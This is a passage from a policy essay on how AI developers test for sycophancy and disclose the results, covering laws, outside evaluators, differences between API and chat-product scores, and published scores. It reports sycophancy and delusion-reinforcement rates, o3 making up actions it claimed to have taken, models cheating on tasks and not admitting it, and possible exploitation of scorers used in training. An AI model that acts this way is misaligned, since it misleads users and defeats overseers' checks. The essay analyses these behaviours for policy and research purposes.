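The argument assumes that buyers know the developer has a result, are sceptical if the developer doesn't publish it, and agree on which results are good. It also assumes that the developer can publish cheaply and can't lie about the result, either because buyers can check it or because the law punishes fraud.

Sycophancy fits these assumptions poorly. Customers have no shared test, so a developer can run several and publish only its best score. Some users like flattery, so a high sycophancy score may not put them off. Most importantly, outsiders rarely know whether a developer has run a test.

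Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) how this last kind of uncertainty lets companies hide bad results. In the example, suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having run the test. A silent developer might be hiding a bad score or might have no score, so buyers assume a rate of about 34%. The developers at 10%, 20% and 30% publish if they have tested. Those at 40% and 50% stay silent even if they have tested, because the rate buyers assume is lower than their true rates.

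A law that required every developer to run the test would remove this excuse. Buyers would know that a developer that published no score still had one, and the original argument would apply again. In theory, such a law could lead developers to publish their results even if it didn't require them to, provided buyers paid attention.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A duty to publish test results can discourage testing if testing remains voluntary. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares two disclosure rules for companies that can choose whether to investigate their products. A company that investigates can withhold bad findings under voluntary disclosure but must publish all its findings under mandatory disclosure, which makes investigating less attractive. Mandatory disclosure benefits consumers by revealing what companies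 already know, but companies may investigate less as a result.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's new model is equally likely to be candid or sycophantic. The developer will earn $20 million if buyers believe the model is candid, $10 million if they believe it is sycophantic, and $15 million if they think the two are equally likely. A perfectly accurate test costs $1 million.

| Rule | Return without a test | Average return with a test | Developer's choice |
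|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and publication are voluntary | $10 million | $14 million | Tests the model and publishes a good result |
| Developer must publish any result it has | $15 million | $14 million | Does not test |
| Developer must test and publish | Not permitted | $14 million | Tests the model and publishes the result |

Under the voluntary rule, buyers expect a developer with a good model to test it and publish the result, so they treat silence as a sign that the model is sycophantic. A developer that skipped the test would earn $10 million. Testing gives it an even chance of earning $20 million or $10 million, less the test's $1 million cost.

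If the law requires developers to publish every result, a developer that skips the test can truthfully say it has none to publish. Buyers then pay $15 million, and the developer saves the cost of the test. A duty to test removes this option. The developer is $1 million worse off than under the second rule, but buyers learn which model they are getting.

The threat of a lawsuit can discourage testing in much the same way. Suppose publication is voluntary and buyers do not expect a test, so a developer that publishes nothing still brings in $15 million. By testing and hiding a bad result, it would average $16.5 million. But if releasing the model after a bad result adds $12 million to its expected damages in court, that average falls to $10.5 million, which is less than the $15 million it would make without testing. If courts also punished companies for failing to test, the expected penalty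 would have to exceed $4.5 million to reverse the decision.

These figures assume that the developer releases the sycophantic model unchanged. If the developer could make the model candid for $3 million, testing would return $17.5 million on average, and there would be no bad result to hide. But if users liked the corrected model less and revenue fell by $8 million, the average return would drop to $13.5 million. Fear of legal liability therefore discourages testing most when the developer expects to find something it does not want to fix. This is more likely to be true of flattery that keeps users coming back than of a failure to report a broken search tool.

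A developer that fixes its next model can still be liable for harm caused by the last one. OpenAI's first emotional-reliance test helped it show that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 improved on the August version, but a plaintiff harmed by the August version could cite the same comparison.

Polinsky and Shavell found that their result also holds under negligence, but not under strict liability. If a company must compensate customers for all the harm its product causes, customers have no reason to pay less for a risky product, and the company gains nothing by hiding the risk. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service could therefore affect both how much developers test and who gets compensation. In practice, compensation for a death or a mental health crisis is never complete, and many users who make a worse decision because of flattery will never sue.

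### What the laws require developers to test

The main laws on advanced AI force developers to do some testing, but little of it concerns how chatbots treat their users.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

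These definitions direct effort towards dangerous capabilities, but they also give developers a reason to run some behaviour evaluations. A company cannot assess whether a model might evade control without studying how it tends to behave. The law also treats some cases of a model deceiving its developer as reportable incidents, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters millions of people, because the harm would be spread over many separate conversations.

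New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

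Audits make it harder for a company to promise a test and then skip it. However, they may do nothing to encourage sycophancy tests. If a company's framework covers only catastrophic risk, an auditor checking compliance with it has no reason to ask about sycophancy.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue.

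But SB 243 does not require operators to test chatbots before release or to measure sycophancy. An earlier draft would have required them to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater use, and to report how often a chatbot, rather than the user, brought up suicide. Legislators removed both provisions. The reporting requirement would have produced a measure of how chatbots behave in real conversations, which is the kind of evidence outsiders most lack.

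In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, evaluations should assess models' propensities as well as their capabilities. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

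The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. This may not cover sycophancy, because a chatbot that praises everyone's business plan is not obviously doing so strategically. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and a developer could decide that emotional dependence is one. The code leaves much of that judgment to the developer, which would also have to pay for the test.

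| Law or code | Main requirement | Sycophancy or emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | Not covered |
| California SB 243 | Suicide protocol, reminders for children and annual reports | Addresses some harms of dependence but requires no test for it |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Not covered |
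| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual audits from 2028 | Covered only if the company's framework includes it |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation of systemic risks, including propensities | Possible, if the developer identifies a systemic risk |

California nearly adopted a direct rule on sycophancy in 2025. The bill, AB 1064, would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably prioritize validating a child's beliefs over accuracy or safety. Developers could hardly have complied without testing for sycophancy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its restrictions were so broad that they amounted to a ban on children using such products.

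### What the attorneys general asked for

In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, and to let independent auditors examine the models and publish their findings without the companies' approval. They also asked the companies to notify users who had received harmful replies. They requested commitments by 16 January 2026.

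Several of these demands resemble proposals in Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025), published a month earlier. It recommended that companies publish sycophancy evaluations before each launch, and that government agencies conduct audits or at least be able to review them. It also called for controlled experiments on whether long-term memory makes chatbots more sycophantic.

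The letter was more specific about sycophancy than any of the five laws and codes, but its signatories could only threaten to enforce existing laws, not compel anyone to run a test. Ten months later, the eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, in a much smaller action than the one 42 attorneys general brought against Meta in 2023. The suits do not show that OpenAI rejected the letter's demands, because many of the claims concern other matters, such as children's data and false claims of safety.

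Public reporting has changed less than the letter's demands would require. Anthropic has published sycophancy results since the letter, but it had been testing for sycophancy long before. OpenAI's Astra card had no separate sycophancy score, but the company may have run such a test privately, which the letter's demand for testing would allow.

### Objections to compulsory testing

Developers often object that rules are inconsistent or too broad. OpenAI responded to the October lawsuits by calling for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta refused to sign the EU code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI's objection supports a general duty to test, because a company that tests alone creates evidence against itself while its rivals create none.

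The lack of an agreed sycophancy score is a more serious problem. A law that specified a test could reward models that are cold or argumentative, and developers could train their models to do well on the published prompts. If the law instead let each company choose its own test, customers could not compare the results. A less ambitious law could require each developer to run the same sycophancy test on its old and new models and explain any large increase in sycophancy.

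Critics of the existing laws make nearly the opposite complaint, that companies have too much freedom to choose. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious company may promise less. Georgetown Law objected to OpenAI's mental health measures for similar reasons. OpenAI had decided which problems to count, did not describe its method in detail and warned that future figures might not be comparable. Compulsory reports on catastrophic risk could also draw staff away from tests that no law requires, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict.

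Testing and liability conflict partly because the same document can be used to improve safety and as evidence in a lawsuit. American hospitals faced a similar problem with reports of medical errors, and a 2005 federal law made certain safety reports confidential and generally unusable in lawsuits. A similar rule for AI developers would reduce the legal risk of testing for sycophancy. But it could also keep a bad result from a family trying to prove that a company knew its chatbot was dangerous. Legislators could limit this problem by protecting only results that a developer promptly reports to a regulator, and by leaving the chatbot conversations themselves available to the court.

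## What outside researchers and evaluators can do

Fear of lawsuits may deter a developer from running a sycophancy test, but outsiders can still test a chatbot once it is released. If an outsider publishes a bad score, the developer gains little by not running its own test. But outsiders depend on developers for access to unreleased models and real user conversations, and some depend on them for money.

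### Who pays and who decides

Third-party evaluators have different amounts of freedom. The table gives the usual arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who chooses the question | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent academics and non-profits | Universities, public grants and donors | Nobody, beyond an ordinary account that the developer can close | The researchers | Normally nobody |
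| Evaluators invited by a developer | Donors or the developer | The developer | The evaluator and developer together | The developer, if the agreement allows it |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The developer, for unreleased models | The institute, within its government's priorities | The government, or the developer if it shared information in confidence |
| Commercial testers | Clients, including developers | The client, or nobody for released models | Usually the client | The client, for private work |

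One organisation can play several of these roles. Transluce, the non-profit lab that simulated users in a mental health crisis, also tested OpenAI's o3 before its release. Transluce found that o3 persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users, according to the lab's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*. The lab is also a contractor to the European Union's AI Office.

Commercial testers are harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique of private evaluation, covers organisations, including the data company Scale AI, that hide some or all of how they test models. Hiding the prompts stops developers from training on them, but readers then can't judge whether the test was fair. A company that sells training data to developers and also ranks their models has a reason not to upset its customers.

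### What invited and government evaluators test

The best-known invited evaluators concentrate on severe risks. METR tracks a capability, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research says its purpose is to protect humanity from potential catastrophic risks, and it spent its three days with GPT-6 Astra looking for deception and sabotage. Apollo's tests evaluate behaviour, but they cover how a model treats its operators more than whether it flatters its users.

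The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar emphasis. In spring 2026, it announced an evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking ability and a partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities. It has also tested whether models cheat on tasks. CyberScoop reported that every model in those tests tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies sycophancy. Its *Ask Don't Tell*, published in April 2026, tests whether the wording of a message affects how readily a model agrees. The researchers wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each as statements that made the same claim with varying confidence. They gave the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two language models judge the replies.

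The models showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when the user made a statement. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe". Telling a model to rephrase the statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The choice of judge affected the scores more than the choice of model, so a laboratory using a different judge might report quite different figures.

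AISI used models that were already on sale, not its special access to unreleased ones, so a university could have run the same experiment. Together with Apollo's and METR's work, this suggests that evaluators use their scarce early access mainly to study dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and that outside research on sycophancy mostly begins after release. Transluce's test of o3 is a partial exception, because a model that claims to have done work it hasn't is telling users what they want to hear.

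### The tested model and the chat product

Most outside researchers test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of prompts and record the replies. Most people instead use a chat product, where the developer may add its own instructions, safety filters and memory, or send sensitive conversations to a different model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs.

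Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether the API and ChatGPT give the same results. OpenAI offered API versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 that were meant to match the models in ChatGPT. The researchers chose 14 opening messages involving mania, conspiracy theories and strange ideas. In one, a user who had slept for two hours thought it was significant that the lifts kept stopping at the right floor.

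Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. The team ran each of the 14 conversations with both models through both routes, for a total of 56. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

Two assistants marked each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours, rating each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The table shows the average total per reply, which can exceed 3 because one reply may contain several instances.

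| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Someone who tested only the API version would have concluded that it almost never suggested outside help, even though its score for this was 40 times higher in ChatGPT. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API, but with only 14 conversations per version, chance could explain that difference.

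The results for sycophancy are less clear. The assistants marked it mainly when they saw open praise, and they agreed poorly, with a correlation of only 0.21 between their ratings of the same replies. GPT-4o's two scores differ by 0.32, well within the margin of error. The study is therefore good evidence that the route can change how a model handles delusions, but weak evidence that it changes how much the model praises people.

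Average scores also didn't show at what point in a conversation a model suggested help. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same average, but GPT-4o suggested help most around the fourth turn and less after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more towards the end. A person drifting further into a delusion would probably benefit more from GPT-5's pattern.

#### A model that changed within two months

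Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from the same 14 tests in mid-August, using GPT-5 as the judge for both. In August, GPT-5's API version showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in testing method is unlikely to explain the reversal.

OpenAI had designed this version to use the same model as ChatGPT, so its name stayed the same when the model changed. OpenAI's October update to reduce emotional reliance may explain the reversal. Until the company published its scores later that month, an outsider who relied on the August results would have had a badly outdated view of GPT-5.

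Outsiders can look for such changes by repeating a test. Suppose a researcher sends the same 200 prompts to a chatbot every week, and it flatters the user in about 30% of replies. If nothing about the model changes, two weekly scores will differ by more than nine percentage points about one time in 20. An alarm set at nine points would therefore give two or three false warnings a year. Raising it to 14 points would reduce that to about one every seven years and still catch roughly nine out of ten jumps from 30% to 50%. A developer could make this monitoring easier by giving each version a date and keeping old versions available.

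#### Sycophancy in four chat products

Klem and Peters made a larger comparison using ELEPHANT, the benchmark based partly on Reddit users' quarrels. They collected 57,000 responses from four models through their APIs and chat products. For 1,000 posts by people other users had judged to be in the wrong, they measured how often each model validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's account of the problem. For 1,000 other conflicts, they checked whether the model told both sides they were not to blame.

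The table combines the four behaviours.

| Model | API | Chat product | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% | +18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% | +10.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% | +18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% | −7.8 |

The models ranked differently when tested through the API than in the chat products. Claude was the least sycophantic through the API but the second most sycophantic in the chat products. A customer who relies on API scores to choose a chatbot could easily pick a more sycophantic one than they intended.

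Some of the increase may be harmless. Claude's largest change was a 31-percentage-point rise in softening its criticism, which may sometimes be ordinary politeness. Telling both people in a quarrel that they are blameless is harder to defend. ChatGPT did this 24 points more often in its chat product than through the API, while DeepSeek did it less often in its chat product, in 43% of conflicts compared with 82% through the API.

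These differences were mostly not due to chance. The researchers sent every prompt to the chat products three times, and for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and behaviour, all three runs led to the same conclusion. They could not tell which product feature caused the differences. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API in the delusion tests, while three of these four models were more sycophantic in their chat products. Because the differences went in both directions, researchers cannot correct API results with a standard adjustment.

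### What only developers can see

Even an accurate test of a chat product cannot show what people normally ask it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes the company's study of real conversations, which found sycophancy in 9% of requests for guidance overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Anthropic started with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies so staff did not have to read private conversations.

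Relationships accounted for 12% of the requests, or about 4,500 conversations. Of these, 25% were sycophantic, or about 1,100, which was a third of all sycophantic conversations. Anthropic therefore concentrated on relationships, even though the rate was higher for spirituality. An outsider could have measured both rates with invented prompts, but would not have known which problem affected more people.

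Much of the academic benchmark ELEPHANT consists of quarrels between friends, partners and relatives. Claude was sycophantic almost three times as often as average on this subject, so a test built from such quarrels may exaggerate how sycophantic the model is in general, even if it accurately measures sycophancy in relationship advice.

Anthropic also used the conversations to find a cause. Users challenged Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on other subjects, and Claude was sycophantic twice as often when they did (18% versus 9%). Anthropic wrote artificial conversations with similar challenges and used them in training. It then had new models continue real conversations, shared by users through a feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6.

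Anthropic acknowledges that other changes to the model could have contributed to the improvement and that its grader may have misclassified some conversations. Staff checked only a small sample by hand, and a Claude model both gave the advice and graded it.

Developers can help outside researchers without sharing user conversations. For example, Anthropic published how often people asked about each main subject, including health (27%), careers (26%) and personal finance (11%). Researchers can use these shares to build a test with a realistic mix of prompts. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a co-founder of Transluce similarly recommends measuring behaviour in real conversations where possible and otherwise building realistic simulated users.

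### Joint research by OpenAI and MIT

Outsiders can also work with a developer's staff. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. Seven of the paper's 11 authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects.

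For people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, voice was associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text. Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes even after the researchers accounted for how people had felt at the start. Participants on average became slightly less lonely over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain that.

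Academics could have recruited these participants without OpenAI; Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment on sycophancy was larger. But the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), needed OpenAI's data. Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and linked 4,076 survey responses to the users' accounts. They could also find the heaviest users of voice mode, whom a survey of the general public would mostly miss. A few people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

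OpenAI staff co-authored a study which found that ChatGPT's heaviest users tended to be worse off, so cooperation with a developer does not always produce flattering results. But the company's concerns influenced the research question. The trial varied ChatGPT's voice, which had worried OpenAI, and not how readily it agreed with people. The same design could compare a more sycophantic version with a less sycophantic one, and OpenAI could extend it to see which users stay for months.

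The table sets out what outsiders can do by themselves and where a developer would have to help.

| Task | What outsiders can do alone | What the developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Compare chatbots on sale | Send them the same prompts | An API that behaves like the chat product |
| Notice a change in behaviour | Repeat the test regularly | Dated versions and notice of updates |
| Measure how often real users receive flattery | Study conversations that volunteers donate | Classifiers run on a random sample of all conversations |
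| Test a model before release | Nothing, for a private model | Early access and enough time |
| Learn whether flattery keeps customers | Run experiments with their own chatbots | A random trial among the product's users |
| Find which part of training caused flattery | Experiment on openly available models | Access to the reward model and training data |

Developers could provide some of this help without revealing much about how they train their models. A reliable API version of ChatGPT, for example, would have saved Kirgis's assistants from copying messages by hand.

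### Permission to test

A developer can also make independent testing harder. Klem and Peters built software that operates the chat products through a web browser, and they warn that bot detection or a website redesign can interrupt it. Companies' terms of service often forbid people to collect replies automatically, so a researcher who tests the real product at scale may risk losing the account. Researchers can work freely through the API, but the behaviour they measure there may differ from the product's.

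The risk that a developer will suspend a researcher's account depends on the subject of the test. A researcher who simulates a thousand suicidal or delusional users may appear to be abusing the service, and the developer's automatic systems could suspend the account before anyone asks about the purpose. Asking for feedback on a thousand business plans is less risky because it looks like the activity of a busy customer.

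*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers for breaking the terms of service, and not to suspend their accounts, if the researchers test in good faith and report problems responsibly. Similar promises already protect people who look for security flaws in ordinary software.

A safe harbour would help most with tests of dangerous conversations and automated tests of chat products. It would not give researchers access to unreleased models or private data. It would be weak if the developer alone decided who was acting in good faith, because the developer could withdraw protection from its critics. An independent body could make that decision instead, though this would add some delay.

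A developer wants to keep its model's weights private, while a tester may want to hide the test prompts so that the developer can't train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes this conflict. Sending a secret test through an ordinary API gives the developer the prompts. A secure computer that neither side can inspect could solve the problem, but the developer would have to cooperate.

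### Money and conflicts of interest

Independent evaluators need funding that doesn't influence their results. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations are too small and unpredictable, and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. An evaluator would have less to fear from upsetting any one company. But the companies could still act together to reduce the fund, or direct it towards subjects that embarrass none of them. Sycophancy affects all their products, so it could be one of the subjects they neglect.

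People who call for more outside evaluation have interests of their own. Jacob Steinhardt's *Building technology to drive AI governance* makes one of the clearest arguments for public sycophancy scores. It argues that developers measure sycophancy and deception "ad hoc, if at all", and that good public scores would lead them to compete on behaviour as they do on Chatbot Arena. Steinhardt is a Berkeley professor who used to work at OpenAI and is co-founder and chief executive of Transluce (SCAI, *Jacob Steinhardt*).

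Transluce would benefit if donors and governments accepted the essay's argument. The essay is open about this connection and invites readers to join Transluce or similar organisations. Its claim that developers measure sycophancy only casually fairly described OpenAI before April 2025 but was exaggerated for Anthropic, which had tested for sycophancy since 2022.

Transluce also gets about 20% of its funding from customers, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used its software for analysing how AI agents behave. Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming results, while developers who buy the software may prefer reassuring ones, and these pressures do not necessarily cancel out. Readers can judge a result more easily if the evaluator publishes its prompts, scoring rules and funding sources.

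In its fundraising appeal, Transluce sought $11 million for a year and planned to spend 15% of it, or $1.65 million, on evaluating new models and urgent risks such as manipulation and harm to children. Even a relatively well-funded non-profit therefore has to choose which behaviours to test, and few others have Transluce's access to developers.

### Standards for independence

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It aims to stop AI companies from evaluating their own safety, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Those employees know what the companies leave out of their reports, but they may also own shares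 in the companies AVERI wants others to audit.

AVERI is a think tank that works out how audits should operate and encourages companies to accept them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as checking developers' safety and security claims and comparing their systems and practices with relevant standards. Such an audit could cover sycophancy if a company claimed to have reduced it or a standard required a test for it, but without either, the auditor might have nothing to check.

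AVERI hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits even if governments do not. That might work for agents that could delete a company's files, because the customer would bear the loss. It seems less likely to help people who use a chatbot for personal advice, since no large buyer negotiates on their behalf. Insurers could demand audits of these chatbots too if lawsuits over emotional dependence became expensive enough.

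Transluce also founded the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence for third-party evaluations. A common standard could help evaluators refuse bad terms, because a developer could not so easily find another evaluator who would accept them. But the evaluators wrote the standard themselves, and a developer can still decline to work with any of them.

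Governments have also begun to publish guidance. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued best practices for third-party evaluators. Its ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible by default, so that readers can see a test's limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible.

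Publishing all the test prompts would let developers train on them, so an evaluator might release half and keep the rest for later tests. For sycophancy, it would also help to publish the date of the test, the judge's instructions, and whether the researchers used the API or the chat product.

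## What happens after a behaviour score is published

Supporters of outside evaluation expect public scores to change behaviour because no developer wants its model ranked as the most sycophantic. In November 2025, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, published a sycophancy score for its new model that was about three times as high as the previous model's, and released the new model anyway. By April 2026, the score had fallen below its original level. The bad score may have contributed to this improvement.

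### What a ranking needs

Ranking models by the scores their developers publish is often unfair because the scores aren't comparable. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 lied in 3.1% of cases on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI reports 27% for Grok 4.20, but it used a modified version of MASK, so some of the gap may come from the modifications.

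Even one company's scores may not be comparable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its latest results directly with those in older cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic switched to a newer model to run its automated audit before testing Sonnet 5, so the results can't be compared with those it had published for Claude Mythos 5.

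An outsider can avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same test. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 44 models this way, using fixed prompts and scoring rules simple enough not to need an expensive judge.

The tester should also run all the models at about the same time, because a ranking that combines scores from different weeks could put two models in the wrong order. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) measured how often a model gave to a partner it knew nothing about. The rate rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. The effect of telling the model about its partner was more stable.

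Customers need the results while they are still choosing between the models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, more than two-thirds of the comparisons covered models at least a year old. Some of those models may no longer be available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it named could no longer be queried by mid-July.

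Even a timely warning may not stop a sale. Microsoft tested two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, published poor results and still offers both to its cloud customers. Its catalogue describes one as less safe than other models Microsoft has evaluated and offers, and its *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* page describes the other as "less aligned". The warnings may have put off some buyers, but the catalogue does not show how many.

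A ranking also puts most of the pressure on whichever developer comes last. Suppose four chatbots flatter users in 50% of replies and a fifth does so in 55%. The fifth could get out of last place by cutting its rate to 49%, and all five would still flatter users in about half of replies. Publishing the rates too would make this obvious, although sycophancy scores do not reliably measure how much harm a model does.

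### GPT-5 and the scores that followed GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares sycophancy in GPT-4o and GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke a sycophantic reply, the version of GPT-4o then in use scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model scored 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5's standard model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

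The standard model's score on the fixed messages was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, which is close to the improvement in real conversations, so GPT-5's improvement was not limited to a few test prompts. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the training and testing scorers all missed the same kinds of subtle flattery, GPT-5 could have learned to use them undetected. OpenAI does not explain how similar the scorers were.

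Customers cannot tell whether the improvement lasted, because OpenAI's recent cards give no sycophancy score to compare with these.

### When a model becomes too discouraging

In its automated audit, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 for sycophancy, which it defined as "unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". Sonnet 5 scored better and was also less likely to encourage delusions. Its lying rate on MASK was 3.1%, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6.

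Sycophancy fell in Sonnet 5, but the model gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic thinks the two changes may be linked. Staff who tried the model early found it cooler and more reserved in personal conversations, and some users inside and outside the company found it cold or preachy.

The change was small, and the model refused harmless requests about as often as before. But it shows why a ranking based only on sycophancy could be misleading. Suppose two models each review 100 flawed business plans and 100 sound ones:

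| | Flawed plans it fails to criticise | Sound plans it wrongly criticises | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Model B would win a sycophancy ranking easily, although it makes more mistakes overall. If the ranking also counted unfair criticism, a developer competing for first place would have to teach its model to tell a sound plan from a flawed one.

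### A worse score and a release anyway

xAI has faced criticism both for not publishing safety results and for the results it published. In July 2025, Fortune reported that the company had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosing any safety testing. xAI issued a card for the model the following month.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) then reported the worse sycophancy score. xAI used a test from Anthropic in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 had scored 0.07. Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 when it reasoned before replying and 0.23 when it did not. Its dishonesty score on MASK also rose, from 0.43 to 0.49 with reasoning and 0.46 without.

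xAI nevertheless wrote in the card that training Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic "reduces its sycophancy". The training may have made the model less sycophantic than it would otherwise have been, but xAI gave no figure for the model without that training. The only comparison in the card showed an increase.

heise online's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate* reports xAI's claim that users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor in about 65% of blind comparisons. xAI's release of the model resembles OpenAI's launch of its flattering update to GPT-4o, except that xAI had a sycophancy score as well as evidence of users' approval. Grok 4.1 also differed from Grok 4 in other ways, including its writing and speed, so the 65% does not show that users preferred the sycophancy.

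The Decoder reported the sharp increase in the score, and Gizmodo cited the figures in an article about Grok's sycophancy. Gizmodo asked xAI for comment and received only an automatic reply.

In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported results from three sycophancy tests. The table combines them with the earlier figures.

| xAI's test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20, one agent | Grok 4.20, several agents |
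|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a user's wrong answer | 0.07 | 0.19 with reasoning, 0.23 without | 0.04 | 0.03 |
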